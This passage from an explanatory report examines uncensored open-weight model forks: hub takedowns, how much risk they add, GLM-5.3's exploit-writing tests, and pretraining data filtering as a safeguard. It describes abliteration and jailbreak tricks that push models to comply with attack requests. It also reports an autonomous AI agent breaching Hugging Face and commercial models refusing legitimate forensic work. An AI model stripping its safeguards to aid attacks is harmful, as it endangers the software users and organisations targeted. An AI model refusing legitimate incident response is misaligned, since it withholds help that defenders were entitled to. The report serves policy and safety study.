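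Bouchaud and Semenzin treat 73% as a minimum for tools of this kind, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual content. The figure could also be too high, because visitors who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again. The researchers removed duplicate requests but deliberately collected nothing that would identify repeat visitors. An AI model sorted the requests, and people checked only some of its decisions. These limits don't make the finding about minors less serious, but the percentages describe requests to a few Spaces, not users of the whole site.

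Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue two days after the audit appeared. Her letter, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), refers to press reports in which Hugging Face admitted a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or outputs across the platform. Hassan asked the company to explain by 20 August what had prevented such filtering and how many Spaces it had removed.

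A few Spaces already have filters. Most of these use a checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, to withhold explicit pictures. Hugging Face could require such a checker on popular image Spaces, even if it can't run a filter for the whole site. The checker would also block consensual adult images, which the audit doesn't object to and some uploaders would want to keep.

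### One deleted fork of GLM-5.3

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a fork of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. This is the best-known removal of an uncensored text model. According to Stokel-Walker, the same uploader kept another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, available to users who accept its conditions, and also advertised an unrestricted version of a different Chinese model.

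Other accounts still offered forks marketed for attacks, including one whose makers claimed it had written working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one and left the others.

A rule about what content is "designed" to do would explain why the company removed a fork advertised for attacks and kept one described only as abliterated. It doesn't explain why other forks advertised for attacks stayed up. Perhaps the deleted fork was the only one anyone reported. Enforcement based on how a fork is advertised is also easy to avoid, since an uploader can delete a few words from the model's name and publish the same weights again.

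### Whether deletion works

10a Labs argues that copying keeps uncensored models available, because deleting an original leaves its repackaged copies online. One producer's 192 originals have roughly 1,800 copies under other accounts. If Hugging Face deleted everything in that producer's account, it would remove fewer than one in ten of those files.

Under Hugging Face's 2022 terms, anyone who made a repository public gave every other user an irrevocable licence to reproduce and distribute it. When someone closed an account, Hugging Face didn't delete copies that other users had made, so a producer who regretted publishing a fork couldn't withdraw it.

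But Hugging Face can remove copies as well as the original, since it hosts both, and 10a Labs could trace nearly all of its entries to a base model. When an original is removed, its copies stay on the site because the company leaves them there. It can't remove copies on Ollama or on people's own computers.

Repackaging is also concentrated, which should make enforcement easier. The table starts from the 8,164 copies and 3,471 originals in the 10a Labs census and shows what would remain if particular accounts disappeared:

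| Repackagers removed | Copies left | Copies per original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,164 | 2.4 |
| The second-largest | 7,228 | 2.1 |
| The three largest | 3,959 | 1.1 |

The case in the second row has already happened. Since 10a Labs collected its data, the second-largest account and all its models have disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why, or whether other repackagers have replaced them.

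Removing the three largest repackagers would halve the number of copies but still leave more than one per original on average. The copies are unevenly spread, so popular forks would keep several while many obscure ones would have none. If Hugging Face closed the three accounts entirely, it would also remove many ordinary models, because one of the three mostly repackages those. Deleting individual files would avoid this, but someone would have to identify the right ones.

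To get rid of a fork, a hub also has to remove the original and all of its converted copies at about the same time. A repackager can convert the original again if it stays up, because much of the work is automated, and most users won't miss the original if they can still download a copy.

Supporters of removal can argue that it only has to deter casual users, and Civitai's ban offers some evidence for this. The re-uploads that 404 Media found were about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted, and people could no longer find them by searching for a name. But more copies may have existed elsewhere, and nobody has measured how far downloads fell.

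Application developers also seem to value convenience, since many more of their projects mention Ollama than a direct download from Hugging Face. Removing an uncensored model family from Ollama's registry would probably affect more applications than deleting an obscure Hugging Face repository, because developers would have to find another source and change their instructions.

Deleted text models are easier to replace than deleted deepfake models. Replacing a deepfake model of a particular person requires training on pictures of that person, while replacing an abliterated fork requires only the official release, a free tool and a computer large enough to run the model. Such a computer is easy to get for a small model but hard to get for the biggest ones. Deletion may therefore delay casual users of GLM-5.3 longer than users of a model that fits on a laptop, but it won't stop an organised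 group with money for hardware.

Removal works best for Spaces. They run on servers, so when Hugging Face disables one, everyone loses access at once. Visitors who relied on it have to find another service or install a model, which many people who use browser tools can't do. Hugging Face therefore has the most control over the image tools that AI Forensics audited, and the least over files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

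### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The price includes up to $1 billion to retain employees, according to 蕃新聞's *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

In *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, Stan (2026) writes that US Justice Department officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. As of 29 October, the department had not publicly announced a challenge or a second request (a formal demand for more information in a merger review).

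Those questions concern competition, so regulators could approve the purchase without considering uncensored forks. Huang wrote in the announcement that Nvidia's resources could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation. Better evaluation would let Hugging Face test popular forks instead of relying on their names, but Huang didn't mention changing what the site removes.

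## Whether uncensored forks add to real harm

Taking an uncensored fork off a hub prevents harm only if some of the people who would have misused it can't do the same damage another way. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the extra harm that results from publishing such forks. Without the forks, people would still have search engines, official models that they can trick into answering, and free tools they could use to remove a model's refusals.

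There is good evidence that people build criminal services on uncensored models, but much less evidence about how many of those services would exist without such models.

### Why counting misuse isn't enough

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use uncensored forks in a year and 10% succeed, resulting in 100 frauds. If hubs carried no such forks, 150 of the fraudsters would give up. The other 850 would trick an official model or make their own fork, and 8% would succeed, resulting in 68 frauds. The marginal harm of hubs carrying the forks is therefore 100 − 68 = 32 frauds. Police could correctly report finding a fork on the computer in all 100 cases, even though the forks' availability on hubs added only about a third of the frauds.

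Download counts are even weaker evidence of added harm. They don't show what people did with the files or what they would have used otherwise. Lin and colleagues found 25 uncensored models with more than a million downloads each, but a novelist's download counts the same as a thief's, and a gang that extorts a hundred companies may need only one download.

The size of the marginal risk also depends on what would be missing. A world in which hubs don't carry uncensored forks is quite different from one in which developers never release the weights:

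| Who wants help | If hubs carried no uncensored forks | If developers released no weights |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced attacker | Tricks or modifies an official open model | Has to get past a closed model's safeguards |
| Beginner with bad intentions | Learns to do the same, pays for a service or gives up | Has the same closed models, and fewer services to pay for |
| Novelist whose scene a chatbot refuses to write | Tries other official models or a fork made for fiction | Tries other companies' chatbots |

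If someone tricks an official model into helping with a crime, that crime counts towards the marginal risk of open weights but not of published forks. Evidence about GLM-5.3 and its predecessor is often about the risk of open weights, even when people cite it in arguments about forks.

### Services and applications built on uncensored models

Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 188 web applications whose underlying models they could examine. Of these applications, 52 ran on uncensored models. Their services included erotic role-play and stories, unrestricted chat, help with hacking, and malicious code. One role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

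The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots sold to criminals. This is direct evidence of criminal interest. It also suggests that some users of free models would otherwise have paid for a criminal product. For them, the free model saved money but may not have caused the crime.

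Two definitions in the study make the problem look larger. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as "cybercriminal activities", along with hacking and malicious code. Some of the role-play they found involved children, which is serious, but much erotic fiction is legal for adults. Their definition of an uncensored model also covers some official releases, so a service they counted may not run on a fork.

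10a Labs linked 1,643 GitHub applications to uncensored models and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each.

The "explicitly malicious" class covers software designed for hacking, fraud or making malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". That could include a story generator that works only because its model doesn't refuse. The classifier is also unvalidated. If it caught 90% of the malicious applications and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, a reported share of 25% would mean a true share of about 19%, or roughly 310 applications.

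An application's presence on GitHub also doesn't show that anyone uses it. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or an average of seven each. Many probably have hardly any users. Some may reach more people than their stars indicate, since 110 of the applications connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use a chatbot without installing a model.

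### Which model was behind an attack

An incident report that named a fork and explained why the attacker chose it would be better evidence than a list of applications. But even the fork's name is hard to get, as the best-known AI-driven attacks of 2026 show.

In July an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company didn't know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. The incident could therefore have been counted as a possible misuse of an uncensored fork until OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributed it mainly to one of OpenAI's internal research models, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. This attribution is very reliable, since OpenAI had access to its own records and no reason to claim the attack falsely.

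The security company Sysdig described another case, which it named JADEPUFFER, as the first ransomware operation run entirely by an AI agent. According to a Chinese news report, *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华卫, 2026), the agent broke into an exposed server, encrypted files and demanded payment without human instructions. The report doesn't name the model, so the case isn't evidence for or against the claim that uncensored forks add to real harm.

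Lin and colleagues traced applications to particular models, so their cases are better attributed in that respect, but those links don't identify victims. 10a Labs similarly connected at least one WormGPT clone on GitHub to Venice.ai's paid service or the uncensored fork that Venice commissioned, but the clone's code doesn't show whether anyone used it to commit a crime.

There is also evidence that attackers manage without forks. A consultant at the security company GuidePoint said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could trick GLM-5.2 into helping them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They were discussing the official release. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that its safeguards already allowed help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws).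 An uncensored fork would have added little for this use.

### What Anthropic measured in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 followed about two months later, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that its weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". Their September study is the most detailed evidence of what a current open-weight model could do for an attacker. It examines the model's ability and its willingness separately, though people often conflate the two.

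*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports an ability test in which models had to build a complete exploit for a known bug in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, succeeded in 56, or 14%. On a second set of 100 tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

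An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. All the tests ran on isolated systems.

CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% on the same browser benchmark. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Three independent attempts with a 12% chance of success would produce at least one success about 32% of the time, so partial credit or some other difference in the set-up must explain the rest of the gap. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work, but placed it about four months behind the best American models.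 This assessment supports Anthropic's account of the model's ability, and CAISI, unlike Anthropic, doesn't sell a competing product.

To test willingness, the researchers asked GLM-5.3 to carry out attacks in a simulated world. It complied 64% of the time when given a cover story, 92% with another trick that leaves the weights unchanged, and 100% after abliteration.

The abliterated model was only eight points more compliant for someone who knows the better trick. Vonk says there were 50 trials per variant, so the gap may be as small as four trials, which chance could easily produce. The difference is much larger for someone who simply asks, because abliteration removed nearly all the refusals the official model gave in other tests.

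An uncensored fork of GLM-5.3 should therefore help unskilled people most. But the model needs data-centre hardware, and people who can set that up can probably also find a jailbreak that works. Customers of a hosted service such as Abliteration's don't need the hardware or a jailbreak.

### Why older reassurances carry less weight

A long-standing argument for publishing uncensored models is that they only repeat what anyone can look up. This was fairly persuasive for models that could summarise a web page about malware but not write working malware. It is much weaker for a model that finds unreported bugs, because there are no existing exploits for those bugs to look up.

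Removing refusals matters more in a more capable model, even if the refusal rate falls by the same amount. Suppose an official model complies with 10% of plainly worded requests for an exploit and its uncensored fork complies with all of them. If neither can build a working exploit, the fork adds nothing. If both succeed in 12% of their attempts, 100 requests produce about one exploit with the official model and 12 with the fork.

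The gap between open and closed models has also been shrinking. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. A beginner who wants an advanced model without safeguards therefore gives up less capability by using an open one.

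The argument that people can remove refusals themselves still holds for small models. However, Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,400 on computing to remove them from GLM-5.3, and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. This wouldn't stop a ransomware gang, but it is more than most curious people would pay. A published fork saves its users more money and effort when the model is large, so the argument gets weaker as forks of the largest models appear. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

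Reassurance based on the absence of disasters can quickly go out of date. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the disruption ahead.

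The October disclosures don't show whether uncensored forks add to real harm. Defenders found and are fixing many disclosed vulnerabilities, so a rise in their number is partly good news. Lambert doesn't attribute the October disclosures to GLM-5.3, let alone to a fork of it, and points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

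In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects models to help with the other steps too. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most criminal groups, so the danger comes from agents that help across many tasks and run where no provider can monitor them. If so, tests of exploit-writing alone will understate the effect. Saxe's argument is still a forecast, and the agents it describes could run on an official open-weight model as well as on a fork.

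### Applying the same test to the benefits

Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion is the most cited example of a benefit. Its staff had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They began with commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the work involved submitting real attack commands, which triggered the models' safeguards. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to the account quoted by Fortune (2026).

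The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished work in hours that usually takes days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords in-house. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on Hugging Face's site four days after the disclosure, urges other companies to have an open model ready before they need one.

This is good evidence for open weights, because without them Hugging Face would have had to do much of the work by hand or persuade a provider to lift its restrictions during an emergency. It is poor evidence for uncensored forks, because the investigation didn't need one. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company ran a version quantized by Nvidia, which is a fork but not an uncensored one.

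GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because its safeguards were permissive about this kind of work, which also made it useful to attackers. An uncensored fork of such a model adds little for either group. If a developer trained an open model to refuse all requests involving exploits, an uncensored fork would be more useful to both investigators and criminals.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its report is an account of its own incident. But its conclusion was modest. It wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Defenders can also get access to closed models through programmes like the one for Mythos Preview, but these suit large organisations that can apply in advance better than a small company that has just discovered a break-in.

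Claims about other benefits of uncensored forks need the same comparison. In the hacking exercises described earlier, one abliterated fork did better than its parent, but apparently not because the parent refused tasks. The clearest benefits are probably in fiction and court summaries, where official models do refuse or tone down legitimate material. Nobody seems to have counted how many people rely on forks for this, so it is as reasonable for critics to ask for better evidence of benefits as it is for defenders to ask for better evidence of harm.

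### Evidence that would measure the difference

A randomised trial could measure how much a fork helps beginners. Researchers would give one group an official model, another its uncensored fork and a third only a search engine, then ask all three to attempt a safe stand-in for a harmful task, such as breaking into a practice computer. If 10% succeeded with the official model and 15% with the fork, the trial would need about 680 people in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some participants should also get time to look for tricks that get past the official model's refusals, because real attackers have that time.

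Researchers could also measure the effect by tracking how often criminals mention a fork before and after a hub deletes it, and comparing that with mentions of a similar fork that stayed up. Suppose mentions of the deleted fork fall from 40 a month to 20, while mentions of the other fall from 40 to 36. Deletion would then explain a drop of about 16. But if ten of those mentions shifted to a third fork, the total would fall by only six, so researchers would have to track the whole market. Hugging Face's removal of a GLM-5.3 fork in October and the disappearance of the second-largest repackager were both opportunities for such a study.

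Police and incident responders could collect the most direct evidence. When they seize a computer, they could record the checksum of any model on it, which would distinguish a fork from the official release. Saved conversations might show whether the attacker tried an official model first and gave up on it when it refused. A few dozen such cases would be better evidence of marginal risk than another count of repositories, although they would overrepresent criminals who got caught.

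None of these methods works well for very rare disasters. If uncensored forks doubled the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, ten years without one would still be almost as likely (98% instead of 99%). For harm of that kind, people have to rely on tests of what the models can do and on judgement about who might use them.

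## Whether safeguards can be made to survive modification

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, so any lasting safeguard must already be in the weights and be hard to remove. Refusal training is easy to remove. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, but in biology, the best-studied case, the computing needed to undo it still costs less than $100. This filtering does less to prevent hacking, because hacking ability seems to come largely from general programming skill.

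### Refusing and not knowing

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusals can access it.

Developers can also try unlearning, which is further training meant to erase or scramble what a model knows about a subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps. Each step is one adjustment of the weights, so undoing them takes very little work.

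Refusals aren't reliably harder to remove from newer models either. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compared five pairs of older and newer models after refusal removal. From the older model to the newer one, the change in the share of harmful requests still refused ranged from a fall of 26 percentage points to a rise of 37.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested the alternative of never teaching the model the material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

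Their filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which an AI model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in. A small classifier then classified the rest by their meaning and removed those it labeled dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms.

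The effect of filtering was measured with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards.

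Another of their results matters more for ordinary forks. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles gave the filtered models no knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly disabled a leading safeguard added after pretraining. A producer who fine-tunes a filtered model for tax law is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

The main limitation of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. A second safeguard, added after pretraining, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt.

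The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model's help. This point is reassuring for models as weak as theirs, but less so for a model that could combine fifty papers into a plan.

Filtering also doesn't make a model less willing to help. O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering works on precise facts that appear in few documents, but not on general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. An abliterated fork of a filtered model would probably try to answer a question about pathogens and get it wrong.

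### The price of putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50.

That price excludes the cost of obtaining suitable text. The collection O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on how scarce the removed data is.

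Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Most of these sequences are public, so the data isn't scarce. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about viruses but hardly affected other predictions. Retraining on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

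The strongest follow-up of 2026 seems to be a November study from the Swiss university EPFL. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the pretraining data and then used some of them to push the model away from the subject. Medicine stood in for a dangerous field. In simplified form, an ordinary training step changes the weights θ like this:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the error smaller. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one step that made the error on medical documents, L_F, larger:

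θ ← θ + cη∇L_F(θ)

The number c sets the strength of the push. It was 3 for their largest model and 5 for the others. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
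| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the cost of recovery by three in the smallest model and by twenty in the largest, which suggests that it may work better still at the sizes people actually use. But 2.09 million tokens is only a few hundred research papers, or about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. (These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in the earlier study, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, not whether it answers questions correctly.)

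*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes another alternative to suppression, a finer filter that removes individual words instead of whole documents. By the end of the longest attacks, models with this filter performed about as well on medical questions as models with suppression.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI reported a similar experiment on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which builds on the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. As Moonshot gave the model more training, its ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the general data for a middle stage of training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before publishing the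 weights and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot tested its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task to get its own code running on the target. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

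The cuts took away 9.5 of the 57 points the new model would otherwise have gained on its predecessor, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But an attacker who can run the model all week can make more than three attempts.

There are two likely reasons why so much ability remained. Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the company probably left the original pretraining data unchanged, including anything it contained about hacking. But K3 had the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks, so much of the improvement must have come from the later training that Moonshot kept, most of all from general practice in writing and running code.

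Filtering training data would probably work less well for hacking than for the biology in Deep Ignorance. A model can't work out most facts about a virus from other subjects, so it won't learn them if the documents containing them are removed. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to work out what the code does in unusual conditions, and it needs the same skill to fix the flaw. A filter can remove descriptions of attacks, but it probably can't remove that skill and still leave the model good at programming.

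Kimi K3 may be an accidental test of this. British and American government evaluators found it well behind the best American models at attacking a simulated company network. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. This is speculation, based partly on an accusation by a US official. If it is right, a gap in the training data did limit K3's hacking ability, but K3.1 Pro made up most of the shortfall within months, while Moonshot was deliberately removing security data.

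### What honest users lose

Vaccine researchers and security teams need some of the same knowledge as attackers, so filtering it out makes models less useful to them, and crude filters make this worse. In the last phase of the Deep Ignorance training, the blocklist caught 9.4% of documents, but the classifier would have discarded only 5.0%, so it would have kept nearly half of what the blocklist removed. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model also got worse at biology questions, although it declined much less than in medicine.

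Supplying documents in the prompt can make up for some of the knowledge lost to filtering. A hospital could connect a filtered model to its own medical library, so the method's main weakness would help people with legitimate sources. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and offer the complete model to trusted users, though those users would depend on the developer's approval.

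Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Its filtering is in tension with this argument, because removing most of the model's ability to find flaws would have made it much less useful for this purpose. The filtering removed little of that ability, so defenders and attackers both kept most of it.

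The other objection is that durable safeguards could stop people from adapting models for good reasons. This is a serious problem for refusals that nobody can remove, but much less so for filtering. A novelist could still use an uncensored fork of a filtered model to write a murder scene, since the filter removed facts about pathogens but not violent fiction. Hartford's complaint that companies impose their values through refusals is therefore a weak objection to a narrow filter.

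A clinic that needs the missing knowledge can also train it back into the model. This is currently cheap, but it is just as cheap for an attacker with the same data. If later methods raise the cost of recovery to millions of dollars, the objection will become much stronger, because the cost will stop the clinic before it stops a hostile government.

### What a developer should have done before release

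No known method can guarantee that every fork of a capable model will be safe, so it would be unreasonable to demand that of developers. But there is a good case for expecting them to filter hazardous biology out of pretraining data. Filtering costs little, seems to do little harm to general ability, and survives ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who skips it can only add it later by retraining the model from scratch. A company that builds on someone else's pretrained model can't filter the pretraining data itself, but it can choose a model trained on filtered data.

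Developers should also test a model as other people will use it, because testing only the official version reveals little about its forks. Hadley asks them to try removing the refusals. The filtering studies show that developers should also measure what the model can do after retraining on relevant data, and with dangerous documents in its prompt.

The results should be public, and outsiders should check them. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing scores with and without its cuts, which show that the cuts achieved little. The government evaluators who tested Kimi K3 reported that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting to develop exploits, which is useful to know because thousands of people may modify the model.

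When the danger comes from general skill, the developer still has to decide whether and when to publish the weights. Moonshot's policy is to withhold weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is better than no rule, but the limit rises whenever a competitor releases something stronger, however dangerous that is. Closed models are also a poor basis for comparison, since their owners can monitor and withdraw them. A developer could instead set a fixed level of ability, measured with refusals removed, and hold back any model above that level until defenders have had time to fix the flaws the model can find.

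## Who is answerable when a fork causes harm

When a fork injures someone, the company that built it into a product is the easiest party to sue. Under the European Union's new liability rules, it will often be the only one that has to pay. Hobbyists who alter and convert models mostly fall outside those rules, and hubs have legal protection for files that other people upload. The original developer can usually argue that the model was safe at release, though the wording of the EU rules makes that defence less certain than it sounds.

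Suppose a company in Lyon launches a paid health-coaching app in January 2027. The app runs a 4-bit copy of an uncensored fork of a 27-billion-parameter model. A customer asks how much of a common painkiller she can take alongside her other medicine. The official release would have told her to ask a pharmacist. The fork names a dose, she takes it, and it damages her liver.

The developer, a large firm outside the EU, knew that people remove refusals from open models but couldn't prevent it after release. The producer, who uses only a screen name, fine-tuned the model to stop refusing and promised nothing about the result. The repackager converted the fork automatically without testing it. The hub stored both files and could read their labels. The company picked the file, ran it without a filter and advertised the app as reliable. The customer knew only the app's name.

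### The company that deployed it

The customer's strongest claim is against the company, under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

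Under the European Union directive, software counts as a product, including an AI system that runs in the cloud. A company that sells an app under its own name is the app's manufacturer and is liable for the components it builds in. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, the company can be liable for defects in a free software component even though the hobbyist who gave it away is not.

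A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect". A court would consider how people could foreseeably use a health app, and asking it about medicines is an obvious use. A line in the app's terms that tells customers not to rely on its answers wouldn't be enough, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The company's best argument is that the customer is complaining about information, which isn't a product under the new directive. The EU's top court took that view in 2021, under the older rules, in a case about a harmful health tip printed in a newspaper. The customer can reply that nobody wrote and published the chatbot's answer, and that the company sold software that generated advice unsafely. The customer's reading seems better, but courts have yet to apply the new directive to a chatbot.

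She would also have help proving her case. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence it has, such as the name of the file and any test results. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that kept no record of which fork it used would therefore struggle to defend itself.

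The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or invasion of privacy. A person who lost savings to a scam that a fork helped write would have to claim under a different law.

The court may reduce the customer's compensation if she was partly at fault, for instance because she ignored a pharmacist's warning. A third party's conduct doesn't reduce it, so the company couldn't pay less by blaming the producer.

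### The producer and the repackager

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer too. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

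Removing a model's refusals seems to meet the second condition easily. Oddly, the first might not be met if the developer tried removing the refusals before release, as Hadley advises. The developer would then have foreseen the change, and the producer might argue that it wasn't substantial. A court could avoid that result by deciding that foreseeing a change means allowing for it in the design, not just knowing that someone might make it.

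The directive probably doesn't cover the hobbyist producer anyway, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository doesn't count as commercial by itself. A free download can still be commercial if it is part of a business, so a company that commissions an uncensored fork for its paid service is in a very different position from the person in the Lyon case. A hobbyist who charged for downloads would be covered, but accepting donations is harder to classify.

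The same exclusion protects a repackager who works for free. A modifier isn't liable for defects in a part that the modification didn't affect, so a commercial repackager could argue that the refusals were gone before the conversion. But quantizing affects the whole model and can weaken refusals by itself. To support that argument, the repackager would need to compare the fork before and after conversion, which few seem to do.

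The directive leaves national negligence law in place, so the customer could still sue either of them for carelessness. She would have to prove fault and find out who they are.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and systems but doesn't compensate people they injure. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

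The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

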